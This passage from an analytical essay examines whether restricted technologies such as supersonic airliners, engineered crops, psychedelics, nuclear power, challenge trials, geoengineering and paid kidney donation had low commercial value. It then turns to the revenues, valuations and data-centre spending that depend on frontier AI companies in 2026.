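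Boom therefore had to develop its own engine. It first ran the core of a prototype in November 2026. The core is for power generation as well as aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*), and the first product to use it will be a gas turbine for AI data centres. Boom hopes to deliver the first turbines in mid-2027 and to make 50 a year by 2029, according to Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026). At least for now, demand pull is working against the airliner, because Boom can sell the same technology to data centres sooner. Boom says turbine sales will help pay for Overture.

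Overture's customers are not sure it will fly. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, put the chances at 50/50 in early 2026, while the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said it would never happen, according to Yahoo Finance's *United Airlines CEO Sets Boom Overture Odds At 50-50*. In October, Kirby said Boom would miss its 2029 target.

Strong sales of Overture would show that there is enough demand for supersonic travel now, but not that there would have been enough in 1973, because materials and engines have since improved and the world has many more rich travellers. The routes that airlines choose will be more informative than total sales. If they fly Overture mostly over land, the ban was blocking demand that already existed, but if they fly it mostly across oceans, the ban was probably not what held the industry back.

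A failure would be harder to interpret. The ban may have deprived manufacturers of 50 years of experience, which repeal would not quickly restore. The proposed rule would also open overland routes only at reduced speed. The clearest evidence of low value would be a working, certified aircraft that airlines declined to buy. If Boom runs out of money before it finishes one, the size of the market will remain uncertain.

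### Telling cause from effect

A simple diagram has three parts, value, restriction and perceived danger, and arrows that show which affects which.

- **Value → restriction.** If a technology is worth little, few people fight to lift the restriction. This is the arrow that the claim about commercial value needs.
- **Restriction → value.** A restriction closes markets, discourages research and raises costs, as safety rules did for American nuclear plants. This arrow is reverse causation.
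- **Perceived danger → restriction, and perceived danger → value.** Fear gives officials a reason to restrict a technology and also puts off buyers, investors and insurers.

Any of these arrows could produce a history in which restricted technologies tend to be unprofitable. With the third, value and restriction could move together even if neither affected the other. All three applied to Concorde. For example, its noise worried the FAA and also led the authority that runs New York's airports to keep the plane out until late 1977, so the airlines lost nearly two years on their best route.

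Three tests can help to separate the arrows. None of them works perfectly.

1. **What was the technology worth before the restriction?** If it was already worth little, the restriction can't be the whole explanation. But companies often see a restriction coming and cut their plans early, as they may have done with Concorde.
2. **What is it worth in places without the restriction?** If it sells well there, the restriction is probably reducing its value elsewhere. But a ban in a large country can also lower the technology's value everywhere, because companies develop products for the whole world.
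3. **What happens after repeal?** If investment and sales recover, the restriction was holding them down. But recovery can take many years, and the technology or its buyers may have changed in the meantime.

The Soviet Union provides a version of the second test, because it let its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, fly over land. From November 1977 the aircraft carried passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan. The service ended after 55 flights, which carried 3,284 people, or about 60 each. This is weak evidence about demand in the West, since the state set the fares and the Tu-144 was unreliable. But it shows that permission to fly over land was not enough to make a supersonic airliner succeed.

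Together, the first two tests suggest that supersonic airliners were worth little to airlines even without the ban, though the ban reduced their value further. The costs were high from the start, airlines could see them, and ocean routes never supported more than a handful of aircraft.

### Crop research that left Europe

The first test has a different result for engineered crops. Developers test a new crop in outdoor field trials before growing it commercially, and in the EU they have to notify a national authority of each trial. Yearly notifications climbed to about 250 in 1997, so companies and universities evidently thought the crops had a future in Europe. Approvals stopped in 1998, and by 2002 notifications had fallen by about three-quarters. By the mid-2010s there were fewer than 20 a year.

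Research continued in the US, where the rules were looser. Regulators there authorised more than 1,000 field releases in 2002, and usually several hundred a year after that. American and European developers had much the same science, so the gap between them is good evidence that European conditions reduced the value of the research.

It is harder to say which conditions were responsible. In a survey for the European Commission published in 2003, 61% of the private companies that responded said they had cancelled projects on engineered organisms in the previous four years. They most often blamed uncertainty about the law and about whether consumers would accept the products. The legal uncertainty was an effect of the restriction, but the doubts about consumers came mostly from perceived danger. Activists also destroyed many field trials, which would have raised the cost of research under any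 law.

The German chemical company BASF kept trying for longer than most. In 1996 it sought approval for Amflora, a potato engineered to make a purer kind of starch for paper and glue. The EU did not approve it until March 2010, and by then a Dutch starch company was selling a similar, conventionally bred potato. The delay had given customers time to find a substitute. Farmers planted only about 250 hectares of Amflora in 2010 and had stopped growing it by 2012.

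In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stop developing crops only for Europe. It closed two research sites, in Germany and Sweden, and cut about 140 jobs in Europe. The company said that most consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe did not accept the technology, and that it made no business sense to keep investing in products only for those markets.

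BASF kept its plant research going for markets in the Americas and Asia, which suggests that the technology had not lost its value. After the move, the company also had less reason to lobby in Brussels. This fits a pattern in which a restriction lasts longer because it drives away the businesses that might have fought it, but that process is slow. When approvals stopped in 1998, Europe still had an active industry with a stake in ending the pause, and it failed to end it. Low value can help explain why the restriction was still in place in 2015, but not how it survived its first ten years.

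The third test will begin in July 2028, when the EU's easier rules for some gene-edited plants take effect. If field trials and company laboratories return, the old rules were probably a large part of the problem. But shoppers may accept edited plants more readily than plants with genes from other species, so a recovery could also mean that perceived danger has fallen.

### Psychedelic medicine

Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms", strongly alter perception and mood. The Swiss company Sandoz sent LSD to psychiatrists to study from 1947. By the mid-1960s researchers had published more than 1,000 papers on its use in about 40,000 patients, including people with alcoholism, anxiety and depression.

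Doctors were interested in LSD, but it was not profitable. Sandoz mostly gave it away, and the company's main patent on it expired in 1963. A 1962 American drug law had also made research harder by requiring controlled studies. These work best when patients do not know which treatment they have received, but patients who have taken LSD can usually tell. The historian Matthew Oram has argued that the requirement for controlled studies did more than prohibition to end American LSD research. Sandoz stopped supplying the drug in the mid-1960s, amid alarm over its use outside medicine.

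In 1970 Congress placed LSD and psilocybin in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, reserved for those with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A United Nations treaty the following year led most other countries to do the same. Scientists could still apply to study the drugs, but they needed special licences and secure storage, and few funders were interested. The last major American research programme of that period ended in 1976.

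By the first test, capturable value was therefore low before prohibition, though total value may not have been. In 2012 Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen combined the results of six controlled trials from 1966 to 1970, in which 536 people were treated for alcoholism. At the first follow-up, 59% of those who had taken a single dose of LSD had improved, compared with 38% of the others. The early research may have pointed to a useful medicine that no company could have made much money from.

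The second test is hard to run because prohibition covered nearly the whole world. Esketamine, the nearest legal substitute, offers a rough guide. It is a relative of the anaesthetic ketamine, and patients take it under supervision in a clinic. Like psychedelics, it can make them feel detached from reality. In 2019 the FDA approved it for depression that had resisted other treatments, and in 2024 Johnson & Johnson sold more than $1 billion of it. A psychedelic that worked as well might earn a similar amount. But Johnson & Johnson had a patented product and a large sales force, and LSD's supporters had neither in 1970.

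Research revived while the prohibition was still in place. From about 1990 the FDA became more willing to permit human studies, and charities and private donors paid for most of the early ones. A charity founded in 1986 spent decades raising money for trials of MDMA (ecstasy) as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Companies arrived much later. Compass Pathways, which had patented a crystal form of psilocybin, listed its shares in New York in 2020 and was soon worth more than $1 billion. Psilocybin was still in Schedule I, but investors expected FDA approval to open a legal market. The prospect of approval, together with patent protection, had created value that a company could capture, where before there had been almost none.

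Regulators have since given mixed answers:

- In July 2023 Australia began to let specially authorised psychiatrists prescribe MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and psilocybin for depression that has resisted other treatments.
- In August 2024 the FDA declined to approve MDMA and asked for another large trial. In the second of the company's two main trials, 71% of patients who received the drug with therapy no longer qualified for the diagnosis, compared with 48% who received a placebo with therapy. But most patients had guessed which they were taking, and the FDA's advisers also worried about missing safety data.
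- In January 2026 a Czech law took effect that allows psilocybin for medical use.

The FDA's refusal shows why investment alone is a poor measure of recovery. Expected value had returned, but the company still could not satisfy the 1962 rule, and patients could still guess their treatment, a problem that had troubled LSD researchers in the 1960s. Compass had a milder setback in June 2025, when its first large trial found that one dose of psilocybin reduced depression by 3.6 points more than a placebo on a 60-point scale. The result was statistically significant, but investors had hoped for a larger effect, and the company's shares fell by about a third.

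Prohibition probably reduced the value of psychedelic medicine by discouraging the trials that might have settled whether it works. But it can't have caused the expired patent or the difficulty of running a convincing trial, and both would have deterred drug companies in 1970 even if the drugs had stayed legal.

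## Valuable technologies whose restrictions lasted

Supersonic airliners and LSD were worth little to companies before governments restricted them, so their long slowdowns roughly fit the claim about commercial value. Nuclear power, human challenge trials, solar geoengineering and payment for kidneys are harder to explain. Researchers have valued each at billions of dollars or more, and each has faced restrictions for decades.

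### Nuclear power

According to AI Impacts, the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast in 1973 that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, which was less than it had forecast before. The share levelled off at about 20% in the late 1980s. In 2025 it was 18%, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

The decline in American reactor orders began before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities had ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but in 1975 and 1976 they cancelled nine more than they ordered. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, so they needed fewer new power stations of any kind. Reactors were also becoming much more expensive. According to Heninger's nuclear case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s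 cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build.

Heninger mainly blames safety regulators, who kept tightening the rules and sometimes changed them while a plant was under construction. Others put more weight on the difficulty of the engineering. AIER (2026) blames technological complexity as well as the government, even though it comes from a free-market institute. It notes that subsidies passed in 2005 led to four new reactors, but two were abandoned and the other two opened late and far over budget. In 2020 a team of engineers traced 72% of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as design work and supervision. This doesn't settle the dispute, because changing rules also create design work.

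To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger asked what nuclear electricity would cost if Americans could build reactors as cheaply as South Koreans. The American price was about $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction made up 80%, or $120. South Korean construction costs were about a quarter of American ones, which would cut the $120 to $30 and the total to $60. Coal power cost $70 to $160 and gas $40 to $70. Heninger settled on a saving of $20 against coal and roughly nothing against gas. If nuclear power had replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, the saving would have been:

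4 billion megawatt-hours × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also have prevented about 20,000 early deaths a year, and the climate benefit would have been worth about $30 billion.

Nobody can charge for the cleaner air or the climate benefit. The $16 billion, about $50 a year for each American, is a cash saving, but regulators base many American utilities' prices on their costs, so customers would have received much of it. The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison with coal, which supplied only 17% of American electricity in 2025, while gas supplied 41%. A utility that could build a gas plant had little reason to push for cheaper reactors.

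Some other countries banned nuclear power outright.

| Country | Restriction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | In 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected the opening of a finished plant, and parliament then banned nuclear power | The ban remains |
| Italy | After a referendum in 1987, the country closed all four of its plants by 1990 | A new law allows a return, but no reactor has permission |
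| Germany | In 2011 the government decided to close every plant, and the last shut in April 2023 | No plant is operating |
| Switzerland | In 2017 voters approved a ban on new plants | Parliament has voted to lift the ban, but opponents want a referendum |

Austria's utilities had already paid for their plant, so they stood to lose that investment as well as any forecast profits. Germany shut down working reactors. Heninger cites a study which found that closing half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused about 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits of less waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion.

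### Reactors for data centres

Technology companies now want nuclear electricity for the data centres that run AI. *Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026) reports that they had announced deals for up to 13 gigawatts by June 2026. In early October, the utility Constellation signed agreements with Google and Amazon that support almost 1.1 gigawatts of expansion (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal to meet data center power demand*). *Three dormant US nuclear reactors are being restarted* (Hale, 2026) describes plans to reopen closed plants to supply technology companies, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, and Microsoft has agreed to buy all its output for 20 years.

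The US government has loosened its rules on nuclear reactors and offered loans for them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In June 2026 the administration announced $17.5 billion in loans to speed up ten large reactors. Construction could start by 2030 (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*). The loans will pay for parts that take a long time to make, and builders will have to find the money for construction elsewhere.

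These changes give some support to the idea that rich buyers gradually weaken restrictions. But they came about 50 years after American orders collapsed, and the buyers are still cautious. Pendleton and Schuessler found that technology companies prefer to buy electricity from reactors that others build and own. Even if all the announced projects succeed, together they will meet less than 20% of the middle forecast of data centres' extra demand by 2035. The most recent American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened seven years late, whereas developers planned to add 43 gigawatts of solar power in 2026 alone. X-energy received a permit for a new type of reactor in November 2026, but Young (2026) noted in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that costs were still high.

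Technology companies have had less to do with Europe's reversals. Italy's government mainly cited energy security, climate targets and rising demand for electricity, including from data centres. The Senate passed the government's nuclear law by 81 votes to 51 in September 2026, 39 years after the first referendum (Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). In Switzerland, an alliance of parties has submitted more than 131,800 signatures to keep the ban, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026).

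### Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and can find out within weeks, from perhaps a hundred people, whether a vaccine works. In an ordinary trial, they vaccinate thousands of people, give thousands more a placebo, and wait for some of them to catch the disease. During the Covid pandemic, nobody ran a challenge trial of a vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines.

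AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from not using vaccine challenge trials at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Another study, cited in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimated that the trials would have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. The study evidently assumed that each month gained would save 720,000 years. If each person who died lost ten years of life, its range would equal 72,000 to 576,000 deaths, similar to AI Impacts' estimate.

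The main obstacle to the trials was the ethics committees. American law has required such committees to approve research on people since 1974, though no law banned the trials themselves. Heninger argues that a committee gets blamed if a volunteer dies but not if thousands of people die elsewhere because a vaccine was delayed. The committees do allow some challenge trials. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and in 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine based largely on one. But doctors can cure cholera, and in early 2020 they had no reliable treatment for Covid.

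The trials might have saved less time than their supporters thought. The opinion article *Human challenge trials* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020) pointed out that the world was recording nearly 100,000 new cases a day, more than enough for an ordinary trial. Researchers also had to prepare a safe dose of the virus first. Britain announced funding for this in October 2020 and infected its first volunteer in March 2021, three months after it began vaccinating the public. About half of the 36 young volunteers caught the virus, and none became seriously ill. *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* judged the risks clearly acceptable for people who met the entry conditions. But Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* describes a later, disputed finding that the infected volunteers did worse on tests of thinking.

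Even if a faster trial was worth trillions of dollars to the world, a drug company could have captured little of that. Pfizer sold about $37 billion of Covid vaccine in 2021, and its sales that year depended largely on how fast it could make doses. Approval two months earlier would have brought some sales forward without creating a new market. A company might still have gained by getting ahead of its rivals or by saving money on a smaller trial. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three major efforts to set up challenge studies, including one by Johnson & Johnson. Companies therefore had a real financial incentive, but it was a small fraction of AI Impacts' estimate of the value to the world.

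### Cooling the planet with aerosols

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. In the geoengineering case study from AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, about a thousand times as much.

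The benefit of solar geoengineering is less certain than its cost. Scientists understand its likely effect on global temperature fairly well but are still unsure about other physical effects, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reported that more than 40 experts warned in 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and could, for example, make winters warmer in northern Eurasia. Outdoor experiments could settle some of these questions, but opponents have stopped most of the experiments.

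Scientists were the first to resist geoengineering. They published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when the Nobel prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued for studying it. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Experiments met wider opposition. Harvard researchers planned to release a few kilograms of material from a balloon over northern Sweden and measure how it spread. AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering* lists campaign groups, Greta Thunberg and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, among the opponents. The team called off its 2021 flight and abandoned the project in 2024. The amount of material was far too small to affect the climate, so opponents were mostly worried about what the experiment might lead to.

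It is hard to find anyone who could have earned much from geoengineering. A company can't charge for a cooler planet because it can't exclude people who don't pay. Oil companies might want geoengineering to protect their market, but Heninger judged their net gain to be marginal. A coastal city could build sea walls for about the same money or less. A large country might gain around $10 billion a year, enough to attract interest but small compared with the diplomatic trouble of altering everyone's weather. Rick Korzekwa, Heninger's colleague at AI Impacts, was not surprised that nobody had deployed the technology, since warming is not yet very costly and the particles would take effect within months or years. He found the lack of research harder to explain.

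Companies have recently started trying to profit from solar geoengineering. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico and began to sell "cooling credits", and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Stardust, which hopes to sell its system to governments, raised $60 million in 2025. Chalmin (2026), who campaigns against the technology, warned in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that research funding was "increasing massively".

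Restrictions on solar radiation modification are growing too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many US state legislatures considered bills to ban or strictly regulate it between 2024 and 2026. Tennessee passed the first ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Many supporters of these laws were worried about "chemtrails", chemicals they falsely believed ordinary aircraft were secretly spraying. The bans therefore had little to do with the scientists and environmental groups who held the technology back for most of its history.

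### What AI Impacts concluded

Korzekwa warned that his conclusions from these three cases sounded more confident than he was. He thought social norms strongly influence whether people pursue a technology, especially when regulators can enforce them. He expected that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA, it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business. He also thought scientists have particular influence early on, when a field is small and one respected figure can make a subject acceptable, as Crutzen did.

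He also concluded that limiting the use of a technology slows its improvement. Until about 1970, reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them. With fewer orders, builders had fewer chances to learn, so costs stayed high and discouraged further orders. This is reverse causation again, so the low value of American nuclear power today is a poor guide to what it might have been worth.

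Korzekwa's main doubt was whether anyone had really been tempted. The total value was hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but he could not tell whether the part that tempted someone was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He thought some of the benefit was within reach, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and some public bodies exist to improve health. The doubt is still serious, because in all three cases most of the benefit would have gone to people who could not easily be charged for it.

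### Paying for kidneys

Nearly every country bans payment for kidneys, though patients know they need one, many would pay for it, and the sellers would receive the money. Healthy people can usually live with one kidney, but few will give one to a stranger without being paid, so the ban keeps the number of transplants well below what it could be.

In 1983 Barry Jacobs, a doctor in Virginia, planned a company that would buy kidneys from healthy people, including people in poor countries, and arrange their sale to patients. The US Congress banned the buying and selling of kidneys in 1984, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Around 90,000 Americans are now waiting for a kidney. Surgeons transplanted about 28,000 in 2024, about 6,400 of them from living donors. The alternative is dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, usually three times a week. More than half of the Americans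 who start dialysis die within five years, though many of them are old or have other illnesses.

In 2016 Philip Held and colleagues estimated that the US government could end the kidney shortage by paying living donors $45,000 each. They put the net benefit at $46 billion a year, including $12 billion in savings for taxpayers, who pay for most dialysis. If 20,000 more people a year sold a kidney at that price, they would earn a total of $900 million, and hospitals would earn more from the operations.

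Demand for paid kidneys is evident in Iran, which since 1988 has let people sell a kidney to a fellow citizen through a patients' association. The government pays a fixed reward, and the patient or a charity usually adds a larger sum. Iranian doctors reported that the programme had eliminated the waiting list by 1999, although critics say that many patients never got onto the list. The sellers are mostly poor. In a survey of about 300 of them published in 2001, 85% said they would not do it again.

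People elsewhere buy kidneys illegally. According to an estimate published by the World Health Organization in 2007, 5–10% of the world's kidney transplants involved this trade. In 2011 a New York man admitted to arranging three sales for at least $120,000 each, in the first conviction of its kind under the 1984 law. Sellers often receive only a few thousand dollars, and brokers and surgeons keep most of the rest.

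The ban on organ sales has lasted because many people think buying organs exploits the poor. Doctors' organisations and the World Health Organization have opposed such sales for decades. Countries with public dialysis services have the same ban, so dialysis companies, which would lose customers if more patients had transplants, can't be the main explanation. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Americans objected much more to patients paying donors than to a public agency paying them. A high private price may therefore strengthen the case for the ban, because it suggests that rich patients would get the kidneys.

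The US ban on paying people for their kidneys has lasted 42 years, although there are now legal outlets for some of the demand. In 2007 Congress confirmed that two patients may swap donors if neither donor matches their own patient. In 2025 US regulators allowed the first clinical trials of kidneys from gene-edited pigs, which companies will be able to sell if they work.

### Does capturable value rescue the claim?

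The table compares the four cases by the part of the value that someone could have collected.

| Technology | Estimated total value | Who could have collected some of it | What held the restriction in place | Length by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Reactor makers, utilities and their customers | Safety rules and local opposition, along with high costs | About 50 years |
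| Covid challenge trials | $1–10 trillion | Vaccine makers, but only a little | Ethics committees and medical norms | 52 years for the committees |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Large countries, and perhaps a few contractors | Scientists, campaigners and, recently, state bans | 20 to 52 years, depending on the starting date |
| Payment for kidneys | $46 billion a year | Sellers, brokers, hospitals and taxpayers | Criminal law and a widely shared moral objection | 42 years |

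The claim can reasonably be defended for challenge trials and geoengineering by counting only capturable value, the part that identifiable firms or people could collect. Nobody can charge for a cooler planet, and this is clear without knowing whether anyone ever tried to cool it. The defence is weaker for nuclear power, because utilities could have collected the value. Austria's utilities could not open a finished plant, and Germany's had to shut down working ones.

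The defence fails for kidneys. Jacobs's plans, the prices in Iran and on the illegal market, and Held and colleagues' estimate are evidence of value that doesn't depend on whether the ban lasted. Consumer value is also very high, because patients may die without a transplant. By the standard set out at the start, kidneys are a clear case against the claim. They also show the claim is falsifiable, as long as its defenders accept evidence of this kind.

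They could reply that the value could not be captured, because no large company was able to fight for it. But no such company exists partly because Congress banned the business before it could start. If the lack of an industry always counts as proof of low value, any successful early ban will seem to support the claim, and no case could count against it.

A better reply would limit the claim to cases where organised firms already stand to profit. Potential kidney sellers are scattered, and most don't know that they would ever sell. Blood plasma offers a partial test. American companies may pay donors for it, and they have built a large industry that also supplies European countries where payment is illegal. These firms would make a new American ban much harder to pass. But plasma, unlike a kidney, grows back within days, so the moral objection to selling it was weaker from the beginning.

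All four cases are consistent with Barnett and colleagues' version. Gas and coal can replace nuclear power, ordinary trials produced Covid vaccines, and legal kidney sales would not give a country a quick and overwhelming advantage over its rivals. Geoengineering could be harder to reconcile with their version if warming became so damaging that a country had no other quick way to protect itself, but no country has reached that point.

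## How much money depends on frontier AI

Solar geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but few companies would lose anything if governments banned it. Much richer companies have a stake in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors). Its two best-known makers together already earn more than $100 billion a year. Other companies are spending several times that amount on data centres because they expect far larger sales.

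### What the AI companies earn

The realized value of frontier AI is easiest to see at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, because they sell little besides AI. Google also builds frontier models but earns most of its money from other products.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million, but growth would still have slowed to about 51% without them.

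OpenAI is a private company, so most of its figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors. Its third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth then seems to have stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the company's annual run rate (revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. OpenAI won't say how it calculates this figure, which can change suddenly. The $50 billion it reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, as Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

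| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Money available | $147 billion, including a credit line | $130 billion |

Anthropic was close to breaking even, while OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, and at that rate its reserves would last about three years.

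Revenue leaves out most of the benefit to users. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom just over 100 million pay, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. OpenAI shows ads to some of the others, and in August it expected the ads to bring in $1 billion a year, or about a dollar for each person who doesn't pay. Many of those people probably value ChatGPT at much more than a dollar a year.

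### A small group of heavy buyers

Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, tracks what its American customers spend on AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of these customers paid for an AI product in September. It also notes that Ramp's figures leave out free tools and AI features inside other software.

AI spending by Ramp's heaviest spenders reached a peak in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that they were spending more again in October, when total spending reached a new high. But the total rose by only 1.65% that month, which would amount to about 22% over a year. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue would more than quadruple in a year at its third-quarter pace.

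The median business in the sample spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, while the median business in the top 1% spends $10,200. That 1% accounts for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these firms are in technology, finance and technical services, and engineering teams do 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

Ma (2026) reports in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that 80% of the heaviest spenders on AI are backed by venture capital. Some of them may be paying for AI with their investors' money rather than their own earnings. That makes realized value harder to separate from expected value, because some of the AI companies' current revenue depends on investors' forecasts. If venture investors lost confidence, sales could fall even if the models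 were as useful as before.

Slok also argues that AI has not paid off financially for large American companies outside the technology giants. Profit margins have risen at the giants but not at other companies. This is good evidence that most buyers have yet to capture much of AI's value, but weaker evidence that AI has produced none. Competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers before the savings show up in profits, as it did with most of the innovations Nordhaus studied.

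Recent prices suggest that buyers are getting a growing share of the benefit. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Kharazian found that the average price per token fell 21% in a month, while spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the prices are comparable, customers used nearly 30% more tokens (1.01 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.28) for almost the same money.

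Falling prices also make AI companies depend on new models to maintain their sales. The most advanced models accounted for almost 70% of spending in October, and Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. A company that stopped improving its models while its rivals continued would probably lose customers or have to cut its prices. This risk would be smaller if all the companies slowed down together.

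### What investors have staked on growth

In November Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The sale raised $81 billion, the most ever for an initial public offering, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By 4 December they were trading 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

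Investors bought about 5% of Anthropic, and its $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price assumes that the remaining shares are worth the same. The valuation is still a useful sign of how much of the money at stake depends on future profits. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable costs, was 15% of revenue in the third quarter, at an annual rate of about $10 billion. At 20 times that profit, which would be generous for a company with no prospect of growth, Anthropic would be worth about $200 billion. On this rough calculation, more than 85% of the valuation depended on profits the company had yet to earn.

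Investors are less sure about OpenAI. In early November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By December it had lowered both the valuation and the amount it wanted, and was still struggling to raise $20 billion.

Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and data centres. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The table shows how long Anthropic's total revenue from October 2026 onwards would take to match the commitments at different growth rates.

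| Growth in revenue per quarter | Time to earn $895 billion in revenue |
|---|---|
| None | 13 years |
| 5%, roughly the October pace among Ramp's customers | 6.4 years |
| 10% | 4.6 years |
| 47%, the third-quarter pace | Just under 2 years |

Anthropic can therefore manage the commitments if it keeps growing at near its recent pace, but they will be a very heavy burden if it doesn't. It looks able to make the first payments. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and Anthropic had twice that available even before it sold shares. The total commitments exclude a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

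Larger companies are building most of the data centres. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to projections in Ma (2026), *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*. The 2026 figure is about seven times the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of this money would be spent on ordinary cloud computing even without frontier AI. Some of Anthropic's commitments are payments to these same companies, so adding those commitments to the companies' investment would count some money twice.

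Until recently the largest companies could pay for most of this spending from their own profits, but they now rely more on outside investors and lenders. In one week in October, SpaceX, which owns an AI business, closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by issuing shares. Alphabet's investment pushed its cash flow further below zero, and its shares fell by about 12% in a day.

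Lenders distinguish sharply between strong and weak borrowers. In October, insuring $10 million of Meta's debt against default cost about $115,000 a year, a record for the company but still modest. The same insurance for CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out computing power for AI, cost about $1.1 million. An analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P pointed to "interconnected financing structures", in which large technology companies support data-centre projects or smaller AI companies. A default by a small borrower could therefore cost a large one money too.

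### AI in American growth and share prices

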